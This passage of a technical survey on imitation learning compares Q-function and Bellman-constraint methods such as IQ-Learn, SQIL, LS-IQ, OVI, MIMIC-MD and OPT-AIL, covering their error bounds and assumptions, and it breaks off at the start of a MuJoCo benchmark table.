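The last column gives the total-variation objective for a learner that otherwise follows the route. Each step off the route adds 0.01 for time spent outside the data and another 0.01 for time missing from the route. Crossing the flowerbed is therefore the only optimal solution to the matching problem, and no optimal Q-function can score the footpath higher. The learner loses 3 points whenever it starts at the gate, while a cloned policy that picks between the two actions at random would lose 1.5 on average.

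The mistake happens because the flowerbed and the footpath both have an off-data reward of −1 per step, although the flowerbed is much worse. The recordings do not show this, because an expert on the route has no reason to go near the flowerbed. Better optimisation or more exploration would not help, since the learner already has an exact model of where both actions lead. It needs a recording that starts at the gate, or some other information about the flowerbed's true reward. Even with 100 random recordings, there is a 37% chance that none starts at the gate.

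Fixed rewards give the same ranking. If recorded pairs earn 1 and all others earn 0, as *SQIL* proposes, the flowerbed scores 9 and the footpath 7. *SQIL* shows that its method is equivalent to behaviour cloning plus a regularisation term that contains information about the transitions. That term helps a learner recover from small mistakes, but here it also favours the flowerbed.

Xu, Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether an action leads towards places the expert went. In the trap processes, this test identifies the expert's action, since every other action makes it impossible to return there. At the gate, both actions lead to the route, and the test leaves out what the robot damages on the way.

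Returning quickly to the states the expert demonstrated is probably a good rule for tasks such as balancing or keeping to a lane, where an expert corrects small deviations at once. It is less reliable when recovery requires a different procedure. A driver who has swerved onto the hard shoulder with a burst tyre should stop there, but a learner trained on recordings of normal driving would assign high value to rejoining the traffic.

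A related problem arises if all demonstrated states have equal value. Suppose some recordings pass through a traffic jam that the expert could not avoid. If every recorded pair has a reward of 1, a learner on an unrecorded side street would value the route into the jam as highly as the route to an open road. To value them differently, the learner needs different rewards for different demonstrated pairs, and bounding the rewards does not ensure this.

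### Distance from the data and errors in the Q-function

Even when the expert's action has the highest exact value, errors in a learned Q-function can change the ranking. The calculation below illustrates how much error is tolerable at different distances from the data. It is not a published bound for any particular method.

Consider an infinite process with a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 on recorded pairs and −1 elsewhere. From an unvisited state, the right actions lead to the demonstrations in k steps, and the learner can then follow the expert forever. A wrong action leads to a bad state with no exit. Taking the right actions gives k rewards of −1 followed by an endless series of rewards of 1, so

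Q(right) = (−1 + 2γ^k)/(1 − γ) and Q(wrong) = −1/(1 − γ).

The action gap is the difference between them,

2γ^k/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the gap is 198 one step from the data, 73 at 100 steps and 20 at 229 steps. It shrinks with every step because discounting reduces the weight of the eventual return, but it never reaches zero.

Now suppose the learned Q-function violates the Bellman equation for these rewards by up to ε at each state-action pair. The error at one pair is at most ε plus γ times the largest error in the next state. Repeating this argument along the trajectory gives a maximum of

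ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

In the worst case, the right action's score is too low by ε/(1 − γ) and the wrong action's score is too high by the same amount. The right action is therefore guaranteed to keep the higher score if the action gap exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ^k > ε. The table shows the greatest distance, in steps, at which this guarantee holds.

| Discount factor | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
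|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 21 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 229 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 2,301 | 4,602 |

Beyond these distances the ranking may still be correct, because real errors do not usually all have the worst sign. But the safe distance grows slowly as the error shrinks. With a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the safe distance.

Randomness shortens the greatest safe distance. If each right action on the way back succeeds with probability q and otherwise leads to the trap, the factor γ^k in the gap becomes (qγ)^k. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure at each step, the greatest safe distance falls from 229 steps to 37.

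Minor mistakes are harder to rank below the expert's action than fatal ones. If the wrong action only wastes one step and leaves the learner where it was, the action gap is 2γ^k, which is smaller than the gap for a fatal mistake by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. An error of 0.1 could then reverse the ranking at any distance from the data. To guarantee the correct ranking up to 229 steps away, the learner would need an error of no more than 0.001. A single wasted step reduces the return only slightly, but a learner that chooses to wait every time it is in the same state will never return to the demonstrations.

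## What the learner must know about the environment, and when likelihood training is enough

A learner that relies on a Bellman constraint has to know where actions lead. In the two-step example, it ranks advancing above stumbling in G2 at step 1 because advancing leads to a good state and stumbling leads to B. The two recordings contain neither transition.

The learner can get this information from a model of the environment, its own trials or recordings of other agents. It may not need the information if it can assume enough about the expert's policy to infer the missing actions directly.

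### Recordings alone

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* derives its limit on offline learners from one of the trap processes described earlier. In this process, all but one of the good states are so rare that the recordings miss many of them. The expert's action can be different in every state and at every step, so the recorded actions don't show what the expert would do in the missed states.

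Suppose there are 20 states, two actions and 10,000 recordings. At each step, a learner that has avoided the trap so far has a 0.066% chance of being in a state absent from the recordings, where it guesses wrongly half the time. Its expected loss is 1.7 points over 100 steps and 6.5 points over 200, so doubling the episode length almost quadruples the loss. A cleverer offline algorithm would do no better, because the recordings don't show what the expert does in the missing states or what happens after each action.

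An older example by Ross and Bagnell shows how errors can grow, but not that a learner has to make them. In it, a policy that errs with a small probability ε can lose on the order of εH² points, but behavioural cloning learns the task perfectly from one recording.

The limit also holds if the learner can ask the expert for advice during N episodes of training, as DAgger does. If it ignores the advice, it falls into the trap and learns nothing more until the next episode. It learns most by following the expert throughout, which produces N ordinary recordings. However, N includes every training episode. With many more episodes, a learner could discover by trial which actions lead to the trap, even without an expert.

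### A known model

Knowing the transition probabilities does not help a learner that still trains by maximum likelihood. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* points out that all policies that copy the recorded actions of a deterministic expert still have the same likelihood, and that the worst of them falls short of the expert's expected total reward by on the order of |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states, H is the episode length and N is the number of demonstrations.

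The paper's own algorithm, MIMIC-MD, uses the model differently. It splits the recordings into two halves and copies the expert's action in every state that occurs in the first half. It then chooses actions in the remaining states so that its occupancy matches that of the second half as closely as possible, counting only trajectories that visit a state missing from the first half. Because it must copy the recorded actions, it cannot choose different ones to match frequencies more closely, as plain occupancy matching sometimes does.

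Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explain why this reduces the gap to the order of |S|H^{3/2}/N. As long as the expert stays in states seen in the first half of the demonstrations, the learner can simulate the expert exactly. The probability that the expert has left those states by step t is at most about |S|t/N, and the learner needs the second half only to estimate where these few trajectories go. Estimating a full distribution over the states would give an error of about √(|S|/N). Because only a share |S|t/N of the probability has to be estimated, that error is multiplied by the square root of the share, which gives |S|√t/N. Summing over H steps gives |S|H^{3/2}/N.

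The improvement over offline learning is a factor of √H, which is 10 for an episode of 100 steps. Rajaraman and colleagues describe it as the benefit of planning a recovery. A driver who has left the road can limit the damage by returning to it, but has to know which actions lead back.

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on H^{3/2} in general once there are at least three states. In their example, one action at a rarely visited junction leads to a state that earns 1 point at every later step, and the other leads to a state that earns nothing. The expert may choose differently at each step, and the recordings miss the junction at a constant fraction of steps. Each missing choice changes the expert's expected reward at each later step by about 1/N. These unknown changes partly cancel, so up to H of them create an uncertainty of about √H/N at each step, or H^{3/2}/N over the episode.

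But an expert who sometimes picks the worthless state is not optimal. If the expert is optimal for the true reward, Rajaraman and colleagues can reduce the gap in this example to about H/N, up to logarithmic factors. When the transitions are unknown, assuming an optimal expert does not improve the worst case. The improvement in the example is an argument for inverse methods in particular, since they look for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

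The model can be imperfect. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that an error of ε in solving MIMIC-MD's matching problem raises the bound on its gap by about ε, and that errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect.

### Restricting the Q-functions instead

A learner may not know the transitions but still know something about the possible Q-functions, for example that they are linear in a few features. Whether this is enough depends on whose Q-functions the class contains. One can write the imitation gap in two ways:

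gap = Σ_h E_learner[Q^expert(s, expert's action) − Q^expert(s, learner's action)]

gap = Σ_h E_expert[Q^learner(s, expert's action) − Q^learner(s, learner's action)]

The first line averages over the states the learner visits and uses the expert's Q-function, while the second averages over the states the expert visits and uses the learner's Q-function. If the learner in the two-step example stumbles from G2 at step 1 and otherwise copies the expert, both lines give ½ × (2 − 0) = 1, which is the learner's imitation gap.

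SPOIL, the offline algorithm of Moulin and colleagues, uses the second line. It takes the states and the expert's actions from the recordings. The learner's Q-function changes whenever its policy does, so the class must contain the Q-function of every policy. If all of these Q-functions are linear in d known features, SPOIL needs on the order of d/((1−γ)²ε²) recorded state-action pairs for an expected gap of ε. For general classes, the number of pairs needed grows with 1/ε⁴. The expert's policy can be arbitrarily complex.

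Viano and colleagues point out that conditions like SPOIL's implicitly restrict the environment's dynamics. SPOIL's assumption about the class is therefore, in a sense, information about transitions.

They ask what happens if the class contains only the expert's Q-function. Their algorithm, OVI, uses the first line above, which requires the expert's actions in the states the learner reaches. It learns the policy one step at a time, starting with the first. At each step, it runs the policy learned so far, queries the expert for actions in the states reached, and updates the Q-function and the policy in turn, as SPOIL does.

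Viano and colleagues prove that OVI reaches a gap of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of

H⁵ Q_max⁴ log(|A|) log(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴

expert queries, up to further logarithmic factors. Here Q_max is the largest possible return and |𝒬| is the number of functions in the class. The number of states does not appear. This is compatible with the earlier result that queries don't help in the worst case, because that result assumes no useful knowledge of the Q-function. A class large enough to cover every possible expert in the trap process would have a logarithm that grows with the number of states and steps.

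For any number of states X, Viano and colleagues construct a family of two-step processes with a class of just two Q-functions, one of which is always the expert's. Even with so small a class, any offline algorithm needs on the order of X/ε recordings for some member of the family, whereas OVI needs only one expert query outside the states the expert visits.

Their other negative result concerns methods that derive a policy from the scores, as IQ-Learn and SPOIL do. With three states, two steps and two candidate Q-functions, such a method can lose at least ¼ of a point however many recordings it has. In one process of this size, going left or right at the start is equally good for an agent that then acts correctly, and the expert always goes left. On the right, one of two actions earns 1 point, but the recordings do not show which. The expert's Q-function gives left and right the same score,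 so the learner goes right half the time, whereas a cloned policy would always go left. After going right, the learner guesses wrongly half the time, so it loses ½ × ½ = ¼ of a point on average.

The tie comes from using the expert's true Q-function. With a reward of +1 on recorded pairs and −1 elsewhere, as in the total-variation solution, going left would score 2 and going right −2. That Q-function would solve the problem, but it is not the expert's value under the true reward, so it is not in the two-function class. The theorem so far does not rule out offline methods with richer classes. Viano and colleagues also show that SPOIL succeeds with only the expert's Q-function if the expert is optimal and its recordings cover the state space well enough, though they don't consider this easy to satisfy in practice.

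Even a learner that knows the exact reward can need on the order of X/ε episodes, because it knows which states are good but not which actions lead to them. Viano and colleagues show this with another family of two-step processes, in which the learner can also act in the environment and query the expert.

One experiment tested whether Q-functions are easier to represent than policies by training learners of different sizes on four simple control tasks. The expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had the same number of layers but between 2 and 64 units in each. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories, and interactive methods received 10 rounds of expert labels. The results cover 50 random seeds.

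With 64 units, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the networks shrank, but OVI did best at every size and still performed well with 2 units. SPOIL generally got worse faster than OVI, especially on CartPole and Acrobot. The results fit the theory, but network size is only a rough measure of what a learner can represent. The experiment also used a simplified version of OVI, with one policy for all steps, that the theorem does not cover.

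### Learning the transitions by interaction

Most adversarial and inverse methods cannot query the expert but can try out actions in the environment. When the states and actions are few enough to list, this interaction can replace a known model of the environment. The MB-TAIL algorithm needs on the order of |S|H^{3/2}/ε expert trajectories, the same as MIMIC-MD, plus about H³|S|²|A|/ε² episodes of its own interaction.

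In larger environments, exploration can be the main difficulty. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that standard inverse methods may need on the order of |A|^H interactions to get within half of the best possible return, where |A| is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. This can happen in a tree of states where only one path earns a reward. With two actions and 30 steps, the tree has about a billion paths.

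The expert's recordings show which states a good policy visits, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner's practice episodes in those states. One of their algorithms trains a policy for each step, beginning with the last and working backwards. At each step, the learner starts in states the expert visited at that step, tries different actions, and then follows the policies it has learned for the later steps. The algorithm needs a number of interactions that is polynomial in the horizon.

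This can work better than cloning because training accounts for the learner's own later mistakes. In one of their examples, an agent moves along three rows and earns a point for each step it spends in the top two. The expert stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 moves down with probability 10%, and its later policies go straight ahead. If the learner copies the expert at step 1, it loses 9.9 points on average over 100 steps. The backward method learns to move up at step 1 instead, so a slip at step 2 only returns the agent to the middle row and it loses no points.

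The drawback is that the learner practises from the expert's states, but its own mistakes may take it to other states. Swamy and colleagues prove that the performance gap between learner and expert can grow as H² times the average training error, as it can for cloning. With ordinary inverse methods the gap grows only linearly in H, but training may take exponentially long.

FILTER therefore mixes episodes that start in the expert's states with episodes from the normal start. On four of five simulated walking and maze tasks, it found good policies faster than a strong adversarial baseline. An even mix worked best for walking, and starting every episode in an expert state worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder. All of this requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and a physical robot usually cannot be reset that way.

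Swamy and colleagues also criticise methods that learn a Q-function to obtain a reward. Such a method uses samples to learn the environment's dynamics, which are part of the Q-function, then removes them when it calculates the reward. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to reuse the reward in another environment, but weaker if the aim is to act in the same one, because the learner needs the information about the dynamics to rank actions in unvisited states.

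OPT-AIL, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, propose, applies the Bellman equation to the learner's own experience. In each round, it updates a reward that separates the expert from the learner's earlier policies. It then chooses the Q-function that minimises

BE(Q) − λ max_a Q₁(s₁,a),

where BE(Q) is an estimate of the squared Bellman error on all transitions the learner has collected, and s₁ is the starting state. The estimate subtracts the smallest error that any function in the class could achieve with the same next-step values. This removes the error due to random transitions, which GLADIUS estimates with a second network.

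By itself, the Bellman error restricts the Q-function only where the learner has been. The second term favours Q-functions that assign a high return to the starting state. If that estimate depends on actions the learner has not tried, the learner tries them, and the new transitions either confirm the estimate or lower it. The constraint therefore gradually extends to the unvisited states that could matter.

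Xu and colleagues prove that the number of expert trajectories needed for a gap of ε grows as H²/ε², multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the reward class. The number of practice episodes grows as H⁴/ε², multiplied by the logarithmic sizes of both classes and a coefficient for how hard the environment is to explore. These are polynomial bounds, but they depend on several assumptions:

- The reward class contains the true reward.
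- The Q-class contains the optimal Q-function for every reward in the reward class.
- Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to a function in the Q-class always gives another function in the class.
- The exploration coefficient is small.

OPT-AIL matched or beat earlier methods, including IQ-Learn and FILTER, on eight simulated control tasks. With one expert trajectory, it was the only method to reach or nearly reach the expert's return on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop.

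### Recordings of other agents

Recordings from weaker agents can also supply the missing transitions. Suppose the learner in the two-step example had two extra recordings, one of an agent stumbling from G2 into B and one of an agent advancing from G2 to G1. The learner could then calculate the constrained Q-function derived earlier, which scores advancing above stumbling. The same recordings did not change IQ-Learn's choice because its objective cancels the successor values.

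The extra recordings have to cover the actions the learner needs to compare, but they do not have to show good behaviour. If they contained only the stumble, the learner would have no evidence about advancing from G2, and its score for advancing would depend on how the Q-function generalises. An offline learner cannot check that score by trying the action.

### When cloning avoids compounding errors

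Foster and colleagues back up their experiments on long episodes with a theorem. It covers maximum-likelihood training, which they call log-loss behaviour cloning, with a finite class Π of candidate policies that contains the expert's. If the expert is deterministic and no episode can return more than R, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

gap ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

The horizon does not appear in the bound because a learner and a deterministic expert follow the same trajectory until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree at some point is therefore the same on the learner's trajectories as on the expert's, and training on the expert's trajectories can make it small. If they never disagree, the learner loses nothing, and otherwise it loses at most R. Older analyses averaged the errors over steps and multiplied by the horizon, which gave a bound H times larger.

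A cloned policy of this kind rarely leaves the expert's path, so it has little need to learn how to return. It will still meet states that the expert would visit but that the demonstrations don't include. In those states, whether it picks the right action depends on the policy class.

In the two-step example, the expert advances from G2 at step 2 in one of the recordings. If the learner can assume that the expert acts the same way in a state at every step, it will also advance from G2 at step 1, without using a Bellman equation or knowing where the action leads.

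This assumption also explains why the result does not contradict the offline lower bound. With 20 states and two actions, there are 2^20 deterministic policies whose action depends only on the state and not on the step. For 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the bound is 14% of the largest possible return, however long the episode is. If the expert may act differently at each of 100 steps, there are 2^2,000 policies, and the bound rises to 11 times the largest possible return, which makes it useless. In this case, the logarithm of the number of policies grows in proportion to H. With rewards of up to 1 per step, R can also equal H, and multiplying the two factors gives the familiar H².

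In the 20-state trap process, a cloned policy lost almost all of the 1,000 points available because it learned each step separately from one recording. That recording makes 1,000 random visits to the 19 good states, so it almost certainly includes all of them. A cloned policy that took the same action in a given state at every step would copy the expert everywhere and lose nothing. In that experiment, the Bellman equation therefore supplied information that cloning already had in its data but could not share between steps.

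Foster and colleagues emphasise that practical systems nearly always share parameters across steps. They also prove that learners can gain little beyond cloning when the policy class is small. Even with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, any learner can lose on the order of H/N points, including one that knows the transitions and can query the expert. Interaction can still help when steps do not share parameters. The bound for a version of DAgger then replaces R with the most points that a single wrong action can lose. This loss is small in tasks where mistakes are easy to correct but close to H in a trap process.

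The guarantee is weaker for an expert who acts randomly. The gap then shrinks only as 1/√N, with a constant that depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the return. In the worst case, a learner needs on the order of H² recordings to find a useful policy, even when choosing between only two candidate policies. This lower bound also applies to learners that can query the expert.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

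The strongest assumption in this argument is that the policy class contains the expert's policy. This can fail when a person demonstrates a task for a humanoid robot with a different body, or when a human driver understands hand gestures that a car's sensors miss. Moulin and colleagues add that human behaviour can be inconsistent or depend on things the learner does not observe. They cite a proof that, when the expert's policy is outside the class, finding the closest policy from recordings is computationally intractable under Foster and colleagues' measure of closeness.

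A learner that has to make some mistakes should make ones that lose little reward, but likelihood does not distinguish these from mistakes that lose a lot. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, show that occupancy matching does better in principle. If the learner knows the transitions, it can find a policy whose gap is at most 3/(1−γ) times the smallest distance between the expert's occupancy and that of any policy in the class, plus an error that shrinks with more data. But the algorithm compares every pair of policies, which is impossible for neural networks. They also cite a lower bound showing that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the horizon without further assumptions, so any practical method needs them.

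Like FILTER, their own algorithm, GUITAR, is an inverse method that starts practice episodes in selected states. Its guarantee depends on a "completeness error", which measures how far the policy class falls short of the best possible one-step improvement in the expert's states, for the worst combination of reward and current policy. With unlimited expert data and enough training, the gap is at most H times this error. The bound is linear in H only if the error stays roughly constant as episodes get longer. The error can be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic again.

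Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also argue that a learner should not always practise from the expert's states. A robot that cannot jump as high as a person gains little from practising a basketball dunk from near the rim. They therefore add starting states from recordings of weaker agents that share the learner's limitations. In a maze where a barrier kept the learner from taking the expert's route, this worked better than starting only from the expert's states. The method uses the extra recordings to choose starting points, and the learner still finds out where actions lead by trying them.

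The next table lists each method's assumptions. The last column shows how the gap grows when an episode can return up to H points, leaving out constants, logarithms and the sizes of the function classes. N is the number of expert trajectories, or of state-action pairs for SPOIL and queries for OVI. For SPOIL, H is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ).

| Method | What the learner has | What it assumes | Gap |
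|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, separate steps | Recordings | Deterministic expert | H²/N |
| Cloning, shared steps | Recordings | Deterministic expert in a small policy class | H/N |
| MIMIC-MD | Recordings and transition probabilities | Deterministic expert | H^1.5/N |
| SPOIL | Recordings | Q-class contains every policy's Q-function | H/√N for linear Q-functions, H/N^0.25 in general |
| OVI | Expert's answers in the learner's states | Q-class contains the expert's Q-function | H^2.25/N^0.25 |
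| OPT-AIL | Recordings and interaction | Suitable reward and Q-classes, manageable exploration | H/√N |
| GUITAR | Recordings and a resettable simulator | Small completeness error | H × completeness error, with unlimited data |

The omitted class sizes can matter more than the powers of H. Cloning with shared steps has the best rate in the table, but a policy class that contains a complicated expert may be so large that the bound is useless. When a simple reward explains the complicated behaviour, OPT-AIL's bound may be better even though it shrinks more slowly with N.

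Whether a method beats cloning also depends on which version of cloning it is compared with. Xu and colleagues report that OPT-AIL needs a factor of H fewer expert trajectories than cloning, but they use cloning's worst case, in which the expert acts randomly and each step has its own policy. Cloning then needs on the order of H³/ε² trajectories. When all steps share one policy, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning is H²/ε² if the expert acts randomly, which is the same growth as OPT-AIL's, and H/ε if the expert is deterministic.

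## How practical algorithms enforce the constraint, and what experiments show

A robot's joint angles and speeds can take too many values to list, so a practical learner cannot check a Bellman constraint at every state and action. It represents the Q-function with a neural network and trains the network on small random batches of transitions, each of which records a state, an action and the next state. The constraint becomes a loss on these samples, usually the squared Bellman error

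(Q(s,a) − r − γV(s'))².

The loss is the squared difference between the implied reward and a target reward r, so the learner meets the constraint only approximately, and only at state-action pairs like those in its batches. The expert's transitions all start in demonstrated states, so a loss on those transitions alone cannot assign separate values to the actions in an unvisited state. To do that, the learner also needs transitions that start in unvisited states, usually from its own practice, and a target or penalty that limits the implied reward there.

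### SQIL's fixed rewards

SQIL (2019) meets both requirements with few changes to ordinary Q-learning. It puts the demonstrations in a replay buffer (a store of past transitions) and gives each expert transition a reward of 1. As the learner practises, it adds its own transitions with a reward of 0. Each batch is half expert data and half learner data. If the learner tries an action in a state the expert never visited, that action gets its own target, γ times the value of the state it led to.

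*SQIL* derives the link to regularised cloning mentioned earlier. Let R be the implied reward Q(s,a) − γV(s'). On a demonstrated pair, the loss is

(R − 1)² = R² − 2R + 1, where R = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + [V(s) − γV(s')].

The first bracket is the log-probability of the expert's action. Over a whole demonstration, with the usual discounting, the second bracket telescopes to the value of the starting state. Minimising the loss therefore makes the expert's actions more likely, keeps the implied rewards small and raises the starting value. On the learner's own transitions, the loss is R². Apart from the starting value, SQIL is behaviour cloning with a squared penalty on the implied reward for both the expert's and the learner's state-action pairs. In a Lunar Lander experiment, SQIL seemed to do better than this regularised form of cloning.

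As the learner improves, more expert-like transitions enter the buffer with a reward of 0. If the expert and the learner visit a state-action pair equally often, its average reward falls from 1 to ½. The reward outside the demonstrations stays at 0, so the learner still gains by returning to them, but gains less. *SQIL* found that this did no harm if training stopped once the loss had levelled off.

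### How IQ-Learn's code differs from its derivation

IQ-Learn's code for continuous control also penalises implied rewards on the learner's transitions, which its derivation does not. *LS-IQ* notes that this version performs significantly better. The extra penalty includes the score of each action the learner has tried, so actions in a state the expert never visited no longer have to have equal scores.

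In the two-step example, suppose the buffer contains one transition from advancing in G2 at step 1, which led to G1, and one from stumbling there, which led to B. We keep the step-2 values at 1.31 for G1 and 0.69 for B. For each of these transitions, the online objective contains

−[V(s) − V(s')] − (c/2)R²,

where c is the strength of the penalty. The first part lowers an action's score in proportion to how often the current policy takes the action. The second part moves the score towards the value of the next state, in proportion to how often the action occurs in the buffer.

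*LS-IQ* simplifies this objective. When the actions come from the current policy, V(s) − γV(s') has the same average as R, apart from the entropy bonus. Replacing V(s) − γV(s') with R gives −R − (c/2)R², which equals −(c/2)(R + 1/c)² plus a constant. The learner's transitions therefore have a fixed target reward of −1/c. The same steps give the expert's transitions a target of 1/c, so the method amounts to Q-learning with fixed rewards, much like SQIL.

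The two forms agree if the buffer matches the current policy, but they can differ a lot otherwise. We calculated the scores in G2 for two buffers, with c = 1:

| Buffer | Form of the loss | Score, advance | Score, stumble | Chance of advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 advance, 1 stumble | State values and penalty | 0.16 | −0.15 | 0.58 |
| 1 advance, 1 stumble | Fixed target of −1 | 0.31 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
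| 1 advance, 9 stumbles | State values and penalty | −1.22 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1 advance, 9 stumbles | Fixed target of −1 | 0.31 | −0.31 | 0.65 |

With nine stumbles in the buffer, the first form ranks the actions wrongly because only one transition lets the penalty keep the score for advancing from falling. More practice would correct this. The policy advances 25% of the time, more often than in the buffer, so new episodes move both rates towards 65%.

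When the penalty is extended to the learner's data, the penalty depends on the policy, so the soft policy for Q is no longer exactly optimal for the objective. *LS-IQ* corrects this with an extra learned function that predicts the future sum of squared implied rewards.

Because rewards off the data are negative, it also matters how the code treats the end of an episode. A common shortcut is to count all rewards after the end as zero. If an episode stops when a robot falls, the fall then gives a return of −1. In the infinite process from the earlier error calculation, with γ = 0.99, a learner that takes k steps to rejoin the demonstrations gets a return of (−1 + 2γ^k)/(1 − γ). This drops below −1 when k reaches 70, so a learner that far from the data would score falling above rejoining. If the fallen state instead gets a reward of −1 at every later step, its return is −100, and rejoining is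 always better.

*LS-IQ* handles these absorbing states explicitly. Its fixed rewards also limit the range of possible Q-values, so it clips its training targets to this range, which is −100 to 100 for rewards between −1 and 1 with this discount factor. It reports better results than earlier methods, particularly in environments with absorbing states.

### Adaptive targets and value ceilings

The same two target rewards may not suit every task. RIZE, published in 2025, learns them during training. It penalises

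E_expert[(R − λ_E)²] + E_learner[(R − λ_L)²],

and moves each target λ towards the average implied reward on its own data. For given targets, the best implied reward is λ_L − 1/(2c) where only the learner goes and λ_E + 1/(2c) where only the expert goes. With settings in the range that RIZE used (λ_L = 5, λ_E = 10 and c = 0.5), these rewards are 4 and 11. Both are positive, but the reward off the data is the same for every action, so successor values still determine the ranking.

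*RIZE* presents these limits as a way to keep training stable, but they move with the targets. If the learner and the expert visit entirely different state-action pairs, the learner's implied reward is always 1/(2c) below its target. The target then moves down towards the reward, which lowers the reward again. The reward and target can settle only once the learner's behaviour overlaps with the expert's. This may be why *RIZE* needs a lower learning rate for λ_L, which it describes as sensitive.

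SafeQIL, introduced in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), limits the values themselves. It is designed for tasks where the learner can see the task reward but not the safety rules that the expert follows. A discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The Bellman loss uses the task reward in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones it uses log φ(s), which is about −0.7 when φ is 0.5 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01. This reward is the same for every action in a state, so an action scores higher if it leads back towards familiar states.

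Another loss penalises a score in an unfamiliar state when it exceeds the estimated value of a similar demonstrated state. This ceiling is also the same for every action. Suppose the Bellman targets for two actions are 8 and 6 and the ceiling is 4. The Bellman loss and the ceiling loss have the same weight, so each score settles halfway between its target and the ceiling, at 6 and 5. The actions keep their ranking, but the gap between their scores shrinks from 2 to 1.

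The ceiling prevents the learner from overrating unfamiliar states. IQ-Learn's objective causes a different problem by lowering the scores there without limit. In SafeQIL, the Bellman loss prevents this unbounded decrease.

The table summarises the methods. "Yes" in the last column applies only to actions the learner has tried, or to similar ones if the network generalises well.

| Method | Pairs in the loss or penalty | Implied reward off the data | Can value reach unvisited states? |
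|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn as derived | Expert | No lower limit | No |
| IQ-Learn's code for continuous control | Expert and learner | About −1/c, depending on the buffer | Yes |
| SQIL | Expert and learner | 0 | Yes |
| LS-IQ | Expert and learner | −1/c | Yes |
| RIZE | Expert and learner | λ_L − 1/(2c) | Yes |
| SafeQIL | Expert and learner | log φ(s) | Yes |

### What a semi-gradient leaves out

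The squared Bellman error depends on both Q(s,a) and V(s'), so changing either can reduce it. A full gradient changes both, while a semi-gradient treats r + γV(s') as a fixed target and changes only Q(s,a). Deep Q-learning normally uses the semi-gradient because the full gradient converges slowly and its two parts can conflict. If some Q-function makes the error zero everywhere, the choice affects the course of training but not the solution.

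The choice does change the solution for dual methods, which learn from data that include rewards and look for an improved policy whose occupancy stays close to the data's. At the solution, the Bellman errors are not zero, and they determine a weight for each recorded state-action pair. This weight should equal the visitation ratio, which is the improved policy's occupancy of the pair divided by the data's. The learner then clones the recorded actions using these weights.

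Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of Dual Q-DM, examined this in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the semi-gradient version learns an action ratio instead, which is the improved policy's probability of the action divided by the data's. With the full gradient, the condition for the best V(s) includes the transitions that lead into s, and this gives the Bellman flow condition. The semi-gradient omits those transitions. The remaining condition is

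Σ μ(a|s) w(s,a) = 1,

where μ(a|s) is the data's probability of action a, w(s,a) is the weight, and the sum runs over the actions. The weights therefore average 1 in every recorded state, including states that the improved policy never enters.

A small example shows the effect. Every episode starts in the same state. In the data, half the episodes go left to a good state L and half go right to a bad state R, and actions a and b appear equally often in both states. The improved policy goes left and then takes a, but it would take b if it were ever in R.

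| Pair at step 2 | Share of the data | Action ratio | Visitation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, a | ¼ | 2 | 4 |
| L, b | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| R, a | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| R, b | ¼ | 2 | 0 |

If the policy has a separate entry for each state, the weights in R cannot affect its choice in L. But suppose a network represents L and R so similarly that it gives them the same action probabilities. Cloning with the action ratio then gives a and b equal weight, so the policy takes each half the time. With the visitation ratio, it always takes a. The choice of ratio would have the same effect on the policy in an unvisited state that resembles both.

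Xu, Li and colleagues correct the ratio in a second stage by applying the flow condition. The action ratios at the start are 2 for left and 0 for right, so the improved policy reaches L with probability ½ × 2 = 1 and R with probability 0. Dividing these by ½, the probability of each state in the data, gives state ratios of 2 for L and 0 for R. Multiplying these by the action ratios at step 2 gives 4 for taking a in L and 0 for every action in R.

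The full method repeats this process, each time removing the transitions with zero weight. It matched or beat strong baselines on standard offline benchmarks.

SQIL and LS-IQ choose actions from their Q-values and do not use these weights, so the result does not apply to them directly. A semi-gradient does affect IQ-Learn's online objective. In the two-step example, the value of B cancelled because it appeared both as a successor's value and as the current state's value. A semi-gradient treats the successor's value as a constant, so it lowers V₁(G2) and V₂(B) separately. B then gets a low value, as it should, but the scores in G2 still enter only through V₁(G2), so the two actions there still tie unless the penalty also covers the learner's transitions.

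### Benchmark results

Xu and colleagues report that their robotic control experiments confirm the theory behind Dual Q-DM. The results for other Q-based methods depend heavily on which comparison is made.

IQ-Learn's best-known results come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where it learned from one expert trajectory per task. Garg and colleagues compared it with Ho and Ermon's adversarial method (GAIL), DAC and ValueDICE. The table gives the average returns.

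| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
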